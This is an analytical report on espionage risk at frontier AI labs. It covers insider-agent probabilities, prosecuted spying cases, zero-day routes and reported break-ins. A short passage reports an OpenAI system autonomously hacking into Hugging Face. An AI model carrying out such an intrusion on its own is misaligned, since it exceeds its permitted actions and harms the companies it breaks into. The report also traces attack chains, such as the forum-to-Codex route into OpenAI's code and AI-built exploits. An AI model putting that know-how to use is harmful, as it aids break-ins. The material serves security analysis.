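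Checks before hiring work best at catching false claims, such as a false name, an invented degree or a job the applicant never held. They can also reveal debts or an undeclared business abroad. They are much worse at detecting unexpressed loyalties, and they can't detect a bribe or threat that comes two years later. Monitoring after hiring can catch some of these people if they copy unusual files or log in at odd hours, but it will rarely catch someone who reads only what the job requires and remembers it.

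Senior people are a particular problem. O'Neill told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". US intelligence agencies raised concerns about Huang's relationship, but he kept his access to President Trump and top administration officials. A junior employee who ignored such a warning would probably lose access the same day.

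### How likely an agent is

A simple calculation shows what Coxon's 90% figure for Chinese spies in both OpenAI and Anthropic implies about individual employees. Suppose a lab has n employees, and each has the same small probability p of working for a foreign service, independently of the others. The probability that any one employee is honest is 1 − p, so the probability that all of them are honest is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one agent is therefore

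1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees to have a 90% chance of containing at least one agent, (1 − p)^3,000 must equal 0.1, where p is the chance that any one employee is an agent. That gives a p of about 0.00077, or 1 in 1,300. So someone can think that 1,299 out of every 1,300 employees are honest and still be 90% sure that the lab has an agent. At that rate, the lab would have 2.3 agents on average. Coxon's claim is slightly stronger because it covers two labs. If both have 3,000 employees and the chances at each are independent, p must be about 1 in 1,000.

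Now suppose that only 200 of the 3,000 can reach the lab's most valuable secrets. With p still at 1 in 1,300, the chance that at least one of the 200 is an agent is about 14%. The group may be smaller still for a single breakthrough, since Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need its details. For a group of 50 the chance is about 4%. These results depend heavily on p:

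| Chance that a given employee is an agent | At least one among 3,000 | At least one among 200 | At least one among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 90% | 14% | 4% |
| 1 in 130 | over 99.9% | 79% | 32% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The record of US government espionage might suggest the top one, but it may understate the risk at labs. Several million Americans hold security clearances, and the publicly known American spies since the Second World War number in the low hundreds. Even dividing all of those spies by today's cleared workforce alone gives a rate below 1 in 10,000. That rate leaves out spies who never became known, and the known ones had to get past checks that labs can't fully reproduce. A few thousand people at a handful of AI companies may also attract much more attention per head than several million cleared Americans,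 most of whom know nothing that a foreign service would pay for.

The same arithmetic shows that even a very good screening programme can flag far more honest employees than agents. A programme that caught nine out of ten agents and wrongly flagged only one honest employee in a hundred would be remarkably accurate. At a lab with 3,000 employees and a p of 1 in 1,300, it would still flag about two agents and 30 honest people, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent. Removing everyone flagged would greatly reduce the chance that the lab still had an agent, from 90% to 21%, but the lab would also lose about 30 honest employees.

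One of the model's unrealistic assumptions is that every employee is equally likely to be an agent. Intelligence services choose their targets and prefer people with access to what they want. Suppose the 200 people with the best access are ten times as likely as their colleagues to be agents, while the chance of at least one agent in the whole lab stays at 90%. The chance that at least one of the 200 is an agent rises from 14% to about 62%. If they are only about six times as likely, the chance is 50%. Closer vetting and monitoring of the 200 would lower the chance, but it's hard to say by how much.

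Employees' chances of being recruited are also probably not independent, because they all depend on decisions made by the same foreign service. If the service has never seriously tried to recruit anyone at a lab, it probably has no recruits there, however many people the lab employs. Anyone who is 90% sure that China has an agent inside a lab should be at least as sure that China has tried to get one. If the service has found a method that works, it will probably use it again, so labs may tend to have either no agents or several.

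Choosing n is also harder than it looks. The number of possible agents is larger than the payroll, because cleaners and contractors can plant a device or photograph a whiteboard, and former employees remember what they learned. The number who can reach the best secrets may also be larger than the official access list, because colleagues talk over lunch and junior employees get promoted.

Above all, the gap between 90% and 14% exists only if the lab really limits who can learn what, and Aschenbrenner's 2024 account of the labs gives some reason to doubt that they do. If all 3,000 employees can read everything, any agent can reach the best secrets, and both figures are 90%. Compartmentalisation (giving employees only the information their jobs require) reduces the chance that an agent knows anything important, but does little to reduce the chance that the lab has an agent.

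A lab with thousands of employees could therefore quite easily have an agent somewhere, even if almost everyone there is honest. The lab is much less likely to have an agent who can reach its most valuable secrets, provided that few people have access to them and that it watches those people closely enough to offset the extra attention they get from foreign services. Coxon's 90% may be right for the chance that a lab has an agent somewhere, but it would be a mistake to read it as the chance that an agent can reach those secrets.

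## What the prosecuted cases show

Court cases are firmer evidence than estimates like Coxon's because a prosecutor has to name a person and an act, and the defendant can respond. Since 2019, US prosecutors have brought four cases involving Saudi Arabia, China or Iran against employees of OpenAI, Google and Twitter. Juries have convicted one Google engineer and one Twitter manager. Only the OpenAI case involves a company whose main business is building frontier models, and it has not yet gone to trial.

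### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to his lawyers, he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020 (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, Associated Press, 2026). His job gave him access to the company's offices, but not to the executive conference room where the alleged recording took place (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Company leaders met there, sometimes with government officials.

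On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in that room, plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan had before then used a productivity tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars.

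They also say he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to work out how to build the recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* lists some of the topics he allegedly researched: recording continuously to a memory card, starting when someone speaks, listening live through a web browser, and encrypting the card. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. But if the account of the chatbot research is right, an engineer could make such a device without a government's help. An intelligence service could have given him better equipment, though it might have preferred something cheap and untraceable.

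Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before OpenAI found the first recorder. Prosecutors say that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. That day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the 5 October footage shows him planting a device. That doesn't fit the complaint, since OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier.

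Later filings alleged much more extensive recording. Investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, continuing through September 2026, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Representatives of a foreign government took part in at least one of the recorded conversations. Prosecutors say many of the others may contain trade secrets, and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which he sorted by date and content. OpenAI seems to have found the recorder behind the television within about two days, but if Alfozan did make dozens of recordings, it probably missed most of the eavesdropping.

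Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, Moon reported in late November. In October, OpenAI had said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the uploaded files might be plans, research notes or presentations, and OpenAI made its statement early in the investigation.

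The case illustrates a limit of compartmentalisation, which is that a lab can control access to documents much more precisely than movement around its offices. OpenAI had kept Alfozan out of the meetings, but if the allegations are true, he got round this with a small recorder and a few minutes alone in a room.

#### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the day he allegedly checked behind the television. The royal told him about a planned Saudi AI venture and repeatedly asked him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. According to ABC News, he said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Focal News reports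 that he also had contact with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, which included finding an apartment and getting a Saudi passport for his son. He had booked the family one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, but the FBI arrested him three days before the flight. His wife and son left the day after the arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

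His lawyers say the travel was innocent. According to them, he bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the recorder was allegedly installed, and the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia after their son's birth. He also had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. Someone planning to flee for good might not bother with the interview, or might keep the appointment to avoid suspicion.

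None of the messages made public so far contains an instruction to record anyone. They most clearly show a job offer, and Saudi Arabia has good reason to recruit AI engineers openly. Alfozan might have recorded meetings for a Saudi official, or he might have decided on his own to collect material that would make him more valuable in a new job. Ortutay and Marcelo noted in October that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

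The help Saudi Arabia gave Alfozan after his arrest is weaker evidence of spying than it looks. Its consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail bond, but the kingdom has also provided bail money for citizens accused of ordinary crimes. In 2017 Abdulrahman Sameer Noorah, a Saudi student awaiting trial in Oregon over a fatal hit-and-run, disappeared after the consulate had provided money for his bail, and later turned up in Saudi Arabia. That precedent supports the prosecutors' fear that Alfozan would flee, but it also means that an offer of money and plane tickets doesn't single him out as an agent.

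#### The charge and the fight over bail

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A jury could convict him without deciding whom the recordings were for or why he made them. When the government announced the arrest, though, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and other officials spoke of national security.

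In October investigators were also considering a charge of economic espionage and examining whether Alfozan had planned to share OpenAI's information with Saudi officials, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026), which added that the Saudi government did not employ him. Reports from late November and early December describe no such charge. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that any recording or file reached Saudi Arabia.

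Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. Most of the arguments so far have been about bail. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail. His lawyer had offered nearly all of Alfozan's assets, about $1 million, as security, but Tse asked whether Saudi Arabia would repay him if he fled, and compared the consulate's offer to a blank cheque.

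In November Alfozan's lawyers asked again for his release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming "without support" that the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan would pay half and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest. This partly addresses the judge's earlier worry, since Alfozan would now be risking his friends' money too. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

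"There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post. After more than six weeks with access to Alfozan's messages, the government had not persuaded the judge that it had an espionage case. A bail ruling does not decide guilt, though, and Tse left room for new evidence.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. They argued that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to flee as they had when Tse first detained him, and a federal judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, KQED reported.

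According to allegations that a jury has yet to hear, an engineer with no access to executive meetings recorded many of them and was in close touch with people in a foreign government who wanted to hire him. Calling him a proven Saudi spy goes beyond what prosecutors have charged.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI data centres

The case against Linwei Ding has gone much further. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to much of what he took.

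Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The documents covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips as a single supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between them. Prosecutors said he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. A monitoring system is less likely to flag a PDF made from someone's notes than an internal design document.

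While copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he meant to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government, one with a supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

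Google's security staff first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files while in China. He told them he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He resigned soon afterwards. Google then learned that he had presented himself as head of his start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a US office while Ding was in China. By then, more than a year and a half had passed since he began copying files.

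A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this argument, but his lawyers could hardly have made it if Google had limited access to the people who needed the documents.

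The verdict means Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. It doesn't establish that the government sent him or received the documents. On the evidence, he was a would-be entrepreneur who expected to do better in China if his plans served the state. The government didn't need to recruit him as an agent, because by paying for talent programmes and buying supercomputers it gave people like him a reason to bring technology home. An ordinary counterintelligence search for a handler would therefore have found nobody.

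### The files on Google's processors

In February 2026 prosecutors in California charged three engineers, all Iranian nationals, over secrets about the security of mobile processors. Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked at a chip company. The sisters' jobs gave them access to information on the security and cryptography of Google's Tensor processor, the chip in its Pixel phones.

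Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of files to an outside messaging service, into channels named after the defendants, and that her sister also sent files. Copies later turned up on personal devices and on one of Khosravi's work devices. After Google cut off her access, the couple allegedly photographed computer screens. Prosecutors say she took about two dozen photographs of Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, and that the photographs were opened on a device linked to her while she was there.

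Photographing a screen is a slow way to copy files, but it leaves no record on the company's network. The slowness hardly matters to a thief who wants a few pages about a processor's design, or a training method that fits on one slide. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of copying files this way too.

Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She signed a statement saying she had not shared Google's confidential information outside the company. If the allegations are true, her statement, like Ding's, did little to protect Google.

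The link to a state is weaker than headlines about Iran suggest. Prosecutors allege that material went to Iran, but they charged the three defendants with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage. The defendants may have wanted the files for future jobs. These remain allegations unless a jury convicts them or they plead guilty.

### Twitter's Saudi agents

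The clearest example of a state recruiting a technology company's staff is more than ten years old and comes from Twitter, not an AI lab. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent people and media in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Both could look up users' private details, although Alzabarah's job did not require it.

An aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, cultivated Abouammo in 2014. The aide gave him a luxury watch worth about $20,000 when they met in London, and Abouammo later received $300,000 in payments. Abouammo looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the royal family. Alzabarah allegedly did this on a much larger scale. Prosecutors say he met the aide in Washington in May 2015, started searching within a week of returning, and looked up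 more than 6,000 accounts over the next six months. The accounts included dozens that Saudi police had asked Twitter about.

Twitter doesn't seem to have found Alzabarah by itself. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company he was growing close to Saudi intelligence. Managers confronted him in December 2015, took his laptop and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day with his wife and daughter, and has never stood trial.

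Prosecutors charged both men in 2019, four years after they had left the company. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, money laundering, conspiracy and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on several other counts. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In 2024 an appeals court upheld his conviction as a foreign agent but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence.

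In the Twitter case, an official asked for information, the employee received payments, and a jury found that the employee had acted for a state. The OpenAI case still has none of these elements. The Twitter case also suggests how a state can use the information it obtains. Saudi authorities arrested Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison over a satirical anonymous account. His family believes that the Twitter breach exposed him, though nobody has proved this.

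Alzabarah's escape also explains why prosecutors worry so much about Alfozan's travel. A suspect who reaches a country that won't extradite him is effectively beyond trial, and Alzabarah needed only one day to leave. That is a reason to be careful about Alfozan's bail, but another Saudi engineer's conduct in 2015 is not evidence of what Alfozan did with his recordings.

### Counting only the spies who get caught

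Together, the cases show that employees of major technology companies can take confidential material for months, and that at least one state has bribed such an employee and received what it asked for. This refutes any claim that vetting and monitoring make spying through insiders impractical. The cases are much less useful for estimating how many agents are inside the labs now.

A spy appears in court only if someone notices the theft and identifies the thief, the thief is within reach of US police, and prosecutors decide to bring charges. Alzabarah was identified but escaped the reach of US police. A company may also dismiss a suspect quietly to avoid publicity, or the FBI may leave a known agent in place to learn who is running them. Some suspicions have appeared only in news stories and have not been tested in court, such as the reported Chinese approach to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

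Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that investigators notice half of all agents, that half of those are still within reach, and that prosecutors charge half of the remainder. The chance that any one agent appears in court is then

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

If a lab had five such agents, the chance that none would ever be charged would be (⅞)^5, or about 51%. If each step instead succeeded nine times in ten, 73% of agents would be charged, and the chance that all five would escape charges would be about 1 in 700. A clean public record would therefore be very weak evidence against the presence of five agents in the first case and very strong evidence in the second. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which case is closer to the truth.

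The same numbers can be applied to Coxon's claim. Take someone who is 90% sure that a lab has exactly one Chinese agent and 10% sure that it has none. They then learn that prosecutors have charged nobody. If one agent in eight ends up in court, their confidence should fall only to

(0.9 × ⅞) / (0.9 × ⅞ + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

The lack of Chinese spy cases at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't refute Coxon. If 73% of agents end up in court, someone who was 90% sure that the labs had been infiltrated should still be about 71% sure. But Coxon can't cite hidden spies as evidence either, because the lack of cases gives no one a reason to become more confident, whether they started out 90% sure or 10% sure.

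The delay before charges are filed makes the public record even weaker. Prosecutors charged the Twitter employees about four years after they left, and Ding almost two years after his first upload. Many of the labs' employees joined recently, so even if some are agents whom the FBI will eventually catch, few would have appeared in court by now.

The people who get caught are also probably not typical. Ding advertised his start-up at a public conference. Alfozan, if the allegations are true, left a second recorder in a bag with his own identity card. An agent trained by a professional service would be less likely to make such mistakes, so a security team that studies only past cases may learn mainly how to catch amateurs. Abouammo's bank records showed payments, but an employee acting under threat or out of conviction might leave no such record.

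Counting charges can also exaggerate the number of spies. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor whom they had accused of hiding ties to China. If investigators look hardest at people from certain countries, those people will be over-represented among defendants even if they are no more likely to steal. This matters for the debate about foreign staff that Alfozan's arrest revived. All four cases involve foreign nationals, but Abouammo, the only defendant a jury has found to be a foreign state's agent, was a US citizen.

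## Whether states can get in through unknown software flaws

An intelligence service with nobody inside a lab can still try to break into its computers, perhaps through a zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. States use zero-days every year, and in July 2026 three security researchers with no inside help reached OpenAI's internal code in under three days. But a theft takes more than getting into one system, and nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier lab's model weights.

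### Why one flaw is seldom enough

To steal weights, an intruder has to enter the lab's network, gain wider access, find the files and move them out unnoticed. The lab has a chance to stop the theft at each stage.

States don't always need an unknown flaw to get in. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found that software flaws were the way in for 32% of the intrusions it studied in 2025, more than any other method (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*). That figure includes flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. Of the break-ins to cloud services, which the labs use heavily, only 6% started with a flaw, 14% with an insider and 23% with a deceptive phone call, the trade news site SecurityWeek reports. Criminals carried out many of these intrusions, but states also use easy methods when they work. The Russian state hackers who read Microsoft executives' emails in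 2023 and 2024 got in by guessing the password of an old test account.

Once inside, an intruder has only the rights of the program or account they broke into, and often needs another flaw or a stolen password to go further. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, describes several attacks in 2025 that combined three or more flaws. One, against a SonicWall remote-access device, combined a zero-day with two flaws that SonicWall had already fixed. Attackers couldn't reach the zero-day from outside, so they needed another way in before they could use it.

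The intruder must then search an unfamiliar network without behaving oddly. A lab can make this harder by planting decoy files that no employee has a reason to open.

The size of the weights helps the defender when an intruder tries to copy them out. If a lab capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them at 100 kilobytes a second, transferring one terabyte would take about 116 days.

Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Some intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep network logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how it got in or what it took. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

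Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of catching an intruder at each of the four stages. The intruder then has a 0.7^4, or about 24%, chance of succeeding. A state that makes five independent attempts, each with that same chance, has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. A real lab would learn something from each attempt it caught, which should make the next one less likely to succeed.

Sometimes the first system an intruder enters holds what they want. Charrier and colleagues describe a flaw in Samsung phones that gave attackers all the photos and videos on the device, without needing a second flaw. Algorithmic insights are more exposed to this kind of theft than model weights because they are scattered across messages and code.

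### How states use zero-days

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They linked at least 10 of the 90 to Chinese espionage groups, up from 5 in 2024 but below the 12 in 2023. China's groups have used more zero-days than any other state's for nearly a decade. Google linked five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025.

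For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to states' own espionage groups. These companies sell hacking tools, often to governments. A state without hackers as skilled as China's may therefore be able to buy a way into a lab employee's phone.

State espionage groups favour routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to these groups were in such devices. Most of them can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. An intruder who breaks into a lab's firewall or router can also read passwords and data passing through it, without going deeper into the network.

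A state can also use what it steals in one theft to prepare for others. Charrier and colleagues report that the Chinese operators behind a BRICKSTORM campaign stole intellectual property from technology companies. This may have included source code, which the operators could search for new zero-days. In October 2025, F5, a maker of network equipment, announced that a state's hackers had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed.

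The yearly counts include only zero-days that someone found and disclosed, and SecurityWeek notes that Google could attribute fewer than half of those from 2025. A zero-day that a state used once, against one company, is among the least likely to be counted. The figures are therefore too incomplete to settle the disagreement among RAND's experts over how many zero-days an attacker can keep ready, but they show that China had at least several a year to use on targets all over the world. Charrier and colleagues don't name a frontier lab among the victims.

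### Known break-ins and leaks

The best-known theft of a lab's secrets happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may be right, but no outside investigator could check it at the time.

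A suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter targeted OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI said that the group emailed malicious software to employees, and that the company's security systems blocked the emails sent to work accounts.

Several later incidents began with suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites, and took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. The attacker got no models or code. OpenAI did not identify the attacker, and nobody has publicly linked the theft to a state.

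In March 2026 criminals tampered with open-source software that many AI companies use. Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence group, attributes a series of such attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP in a statement to Congress (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). She warns that one could expose the keys that companies use to reach AI services. The attacks affected Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading labs, and Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. A supplier like this can reveal a good deal about a lab's methods, because its instructions show what the lab wants a model to learn.

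The attack most clearly linked to a state wasn't aimed at any lab in particular. At the end of March 2026, hackers whom Google linked to North Korea put malicious code into Axios, a widely used programming library unrelated to the news outlet. The code ran on a system that OpenAI used to certify its Mac apps as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificate as a precaution and said it had found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data or intellectual property. The group usually steals for money and may not have known that the attack would reach OpenAI.

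Anthropic also had a leak that month, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public software package. It blamed human error. The package did not contain model weights, but any intelligence service could download it. In April Bloomberg reported that a small group from an online forum had used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model without permission, through a supplier's systems. They could give the model tasks, but there is no sign that they copied it. None of the reports connected them with a state.

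#### The route into OpenAI's code

In the most revealing case, researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, began with a flaw in software that processed images on OpenAI's public help forum. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) is their own account. The software's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, so the flaw was not strictly a zero-day. But they had not marked the change as a security fix, and it never reached the version the forum used, so the flaw worked like one.

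Taking over the forum gave the researchers no direct access to OpenAI's internal systems. But employees could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in the login system let the researchers take over some employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of these accounts was connected to OpenAI's internal code through Codex, its coding tool. To prove they had access without reading anything secret, the researchers proposed a harmless change to the code. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

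OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the first report. It also cancelled the affected login sessions and paid the researchers $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The quick repair doesn't show whether OpenAI would have caught a spy, because the researchers reported the flaw several hours before they entered the code.

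This case makes it less reassuring that a thief must pass several barriers. OpenAI had several, but the researchers used two flaws to get past them through its login system and connected tools. Anthropic had a comparable problem, since the testers whose work Mowshowitz described got into its Slack through other companies' software. The intruders reached messages or code in both cases, but neither shows that they could have copied weights.

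An AI system carried out another break-in that July, with no state behind it. OpenAI said its technology had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Rowe (2026) reports in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* that OpenAI expects such attacks to become more common as models improve.

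As of early December 2026, no government, court or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The confirmed incidents at labs and their suppliers exposed discussions, code, customer details and access to models. States have tried to break in, and North Korean code ran on an OpenAI system, but the public record doesn't show that a state stole a lab's important secrets.

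### What changed in April 2026

Researchers had used AI to find software flaws for some years, but turning a flaw into a working attack still took skills that few people had. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at producing working attacks. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced them 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a search that cost less than $20,000.

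Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and software projects so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco. Many companies run these partners' products, so the fixes can protect a lab that never uses the model. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

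Experts disagreed about how big a jump this was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argues there was no sudden jump. He points out that university researchers using AI had found 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and that Google's Big Sleep system had found about 20 by that summer. He also cites a forecast that leading models would score 87% on a software engineering test in early 2026, compared with the 93% that Mythos scored.

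Meserole heads an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, but his examples are sound. They mostly concern finding flaws and general programming, where Epoch AI also saw no clear jump, and provide less evidence about turning flaws into attacks. A test on which models already score around 80% also has little room to show a large jump.

The ability soon spread beyond restricted models like Mythos Preview to models on sale. When the Hacktron researchers attacked OpenAI's forum in July, Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find the flaw and build an attack that worked on their own copy of the software, but a standard memory protection on the real forum stopped it. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 on sale the next day, and Deutscher reports that the new model quickly found a way past the protection.

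Joyce told Congress in June that Google had confirmed only one case of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day. The attackers were criminals, and the software's maker fixed the flaw before they could use it widely. She inferred that states were doing similar research, and expected that other AI-built zero-days were already in use. She described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Asian technology companies, and a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse methods of attack. Google can't count the zero-days that a careful state has kept hidden, even though it sees more attacks than almost anyone.

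So far, AI seems to have helped attackers more with known flaws than with zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined the first eight months of the year. According to a news report on the findings, attackers exploited 141 flaws in that period, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig 2026). Google attributed the rise to faster attacks using dangerous flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One flaw, in software made by BeyondTrust, was found by an AI agent and became public in February. One group of attackers was using it within four days of that, and five more within a week.

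### Whether AI helps the labs or their attackers more

The labs can search their own code for flaws with their best models, including those that found the weaknesses in encryption, months before anyone else has access to them and without asking a supplier for permission. If a lab or a Glasswing partner finds a flaw that a state has been saving, and the software's maker fixes it, the state loses an attack it may have spent years and a lot of money developing.

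Some evidence suggests that software makers can close off a route of attack. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in Google's count for 2025, far less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger protections are working, but they add that attackers have also become better at hiding, so part of the drop may reflect attacks that went undetected.

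AI can also help defenders in the later stages of an intrusion. Meserole notes that AI agents can sort through far more security alerts than people can and pick out suspicious patterns. A lab doesn't have to block every way in if it can reliably detect an intruder searching for its weights. It also has the advantage of already knowing its own network, which an intruder has to learn.

One argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while a lab depends on software from hundreds of suppliers. Suppose a lab uses 500 pieces of software, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If AI helps suppliers halve the risk for each piece, that chance falls only to 92%. Even a tenfold reduction leaves it at 39%. Real flaws differ in how useful they are, but the calculation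 shows why modest improvements in software might hardly affect whether a state can get in.

Finding flaws is also faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said more than 99% of the flaws the model had found still had no fix. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January, Greig reports. That is almost 350 a day, and a security team has to work out which ones matter to it. Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because AI can compare the old and new versions of a program and show them the flaw.

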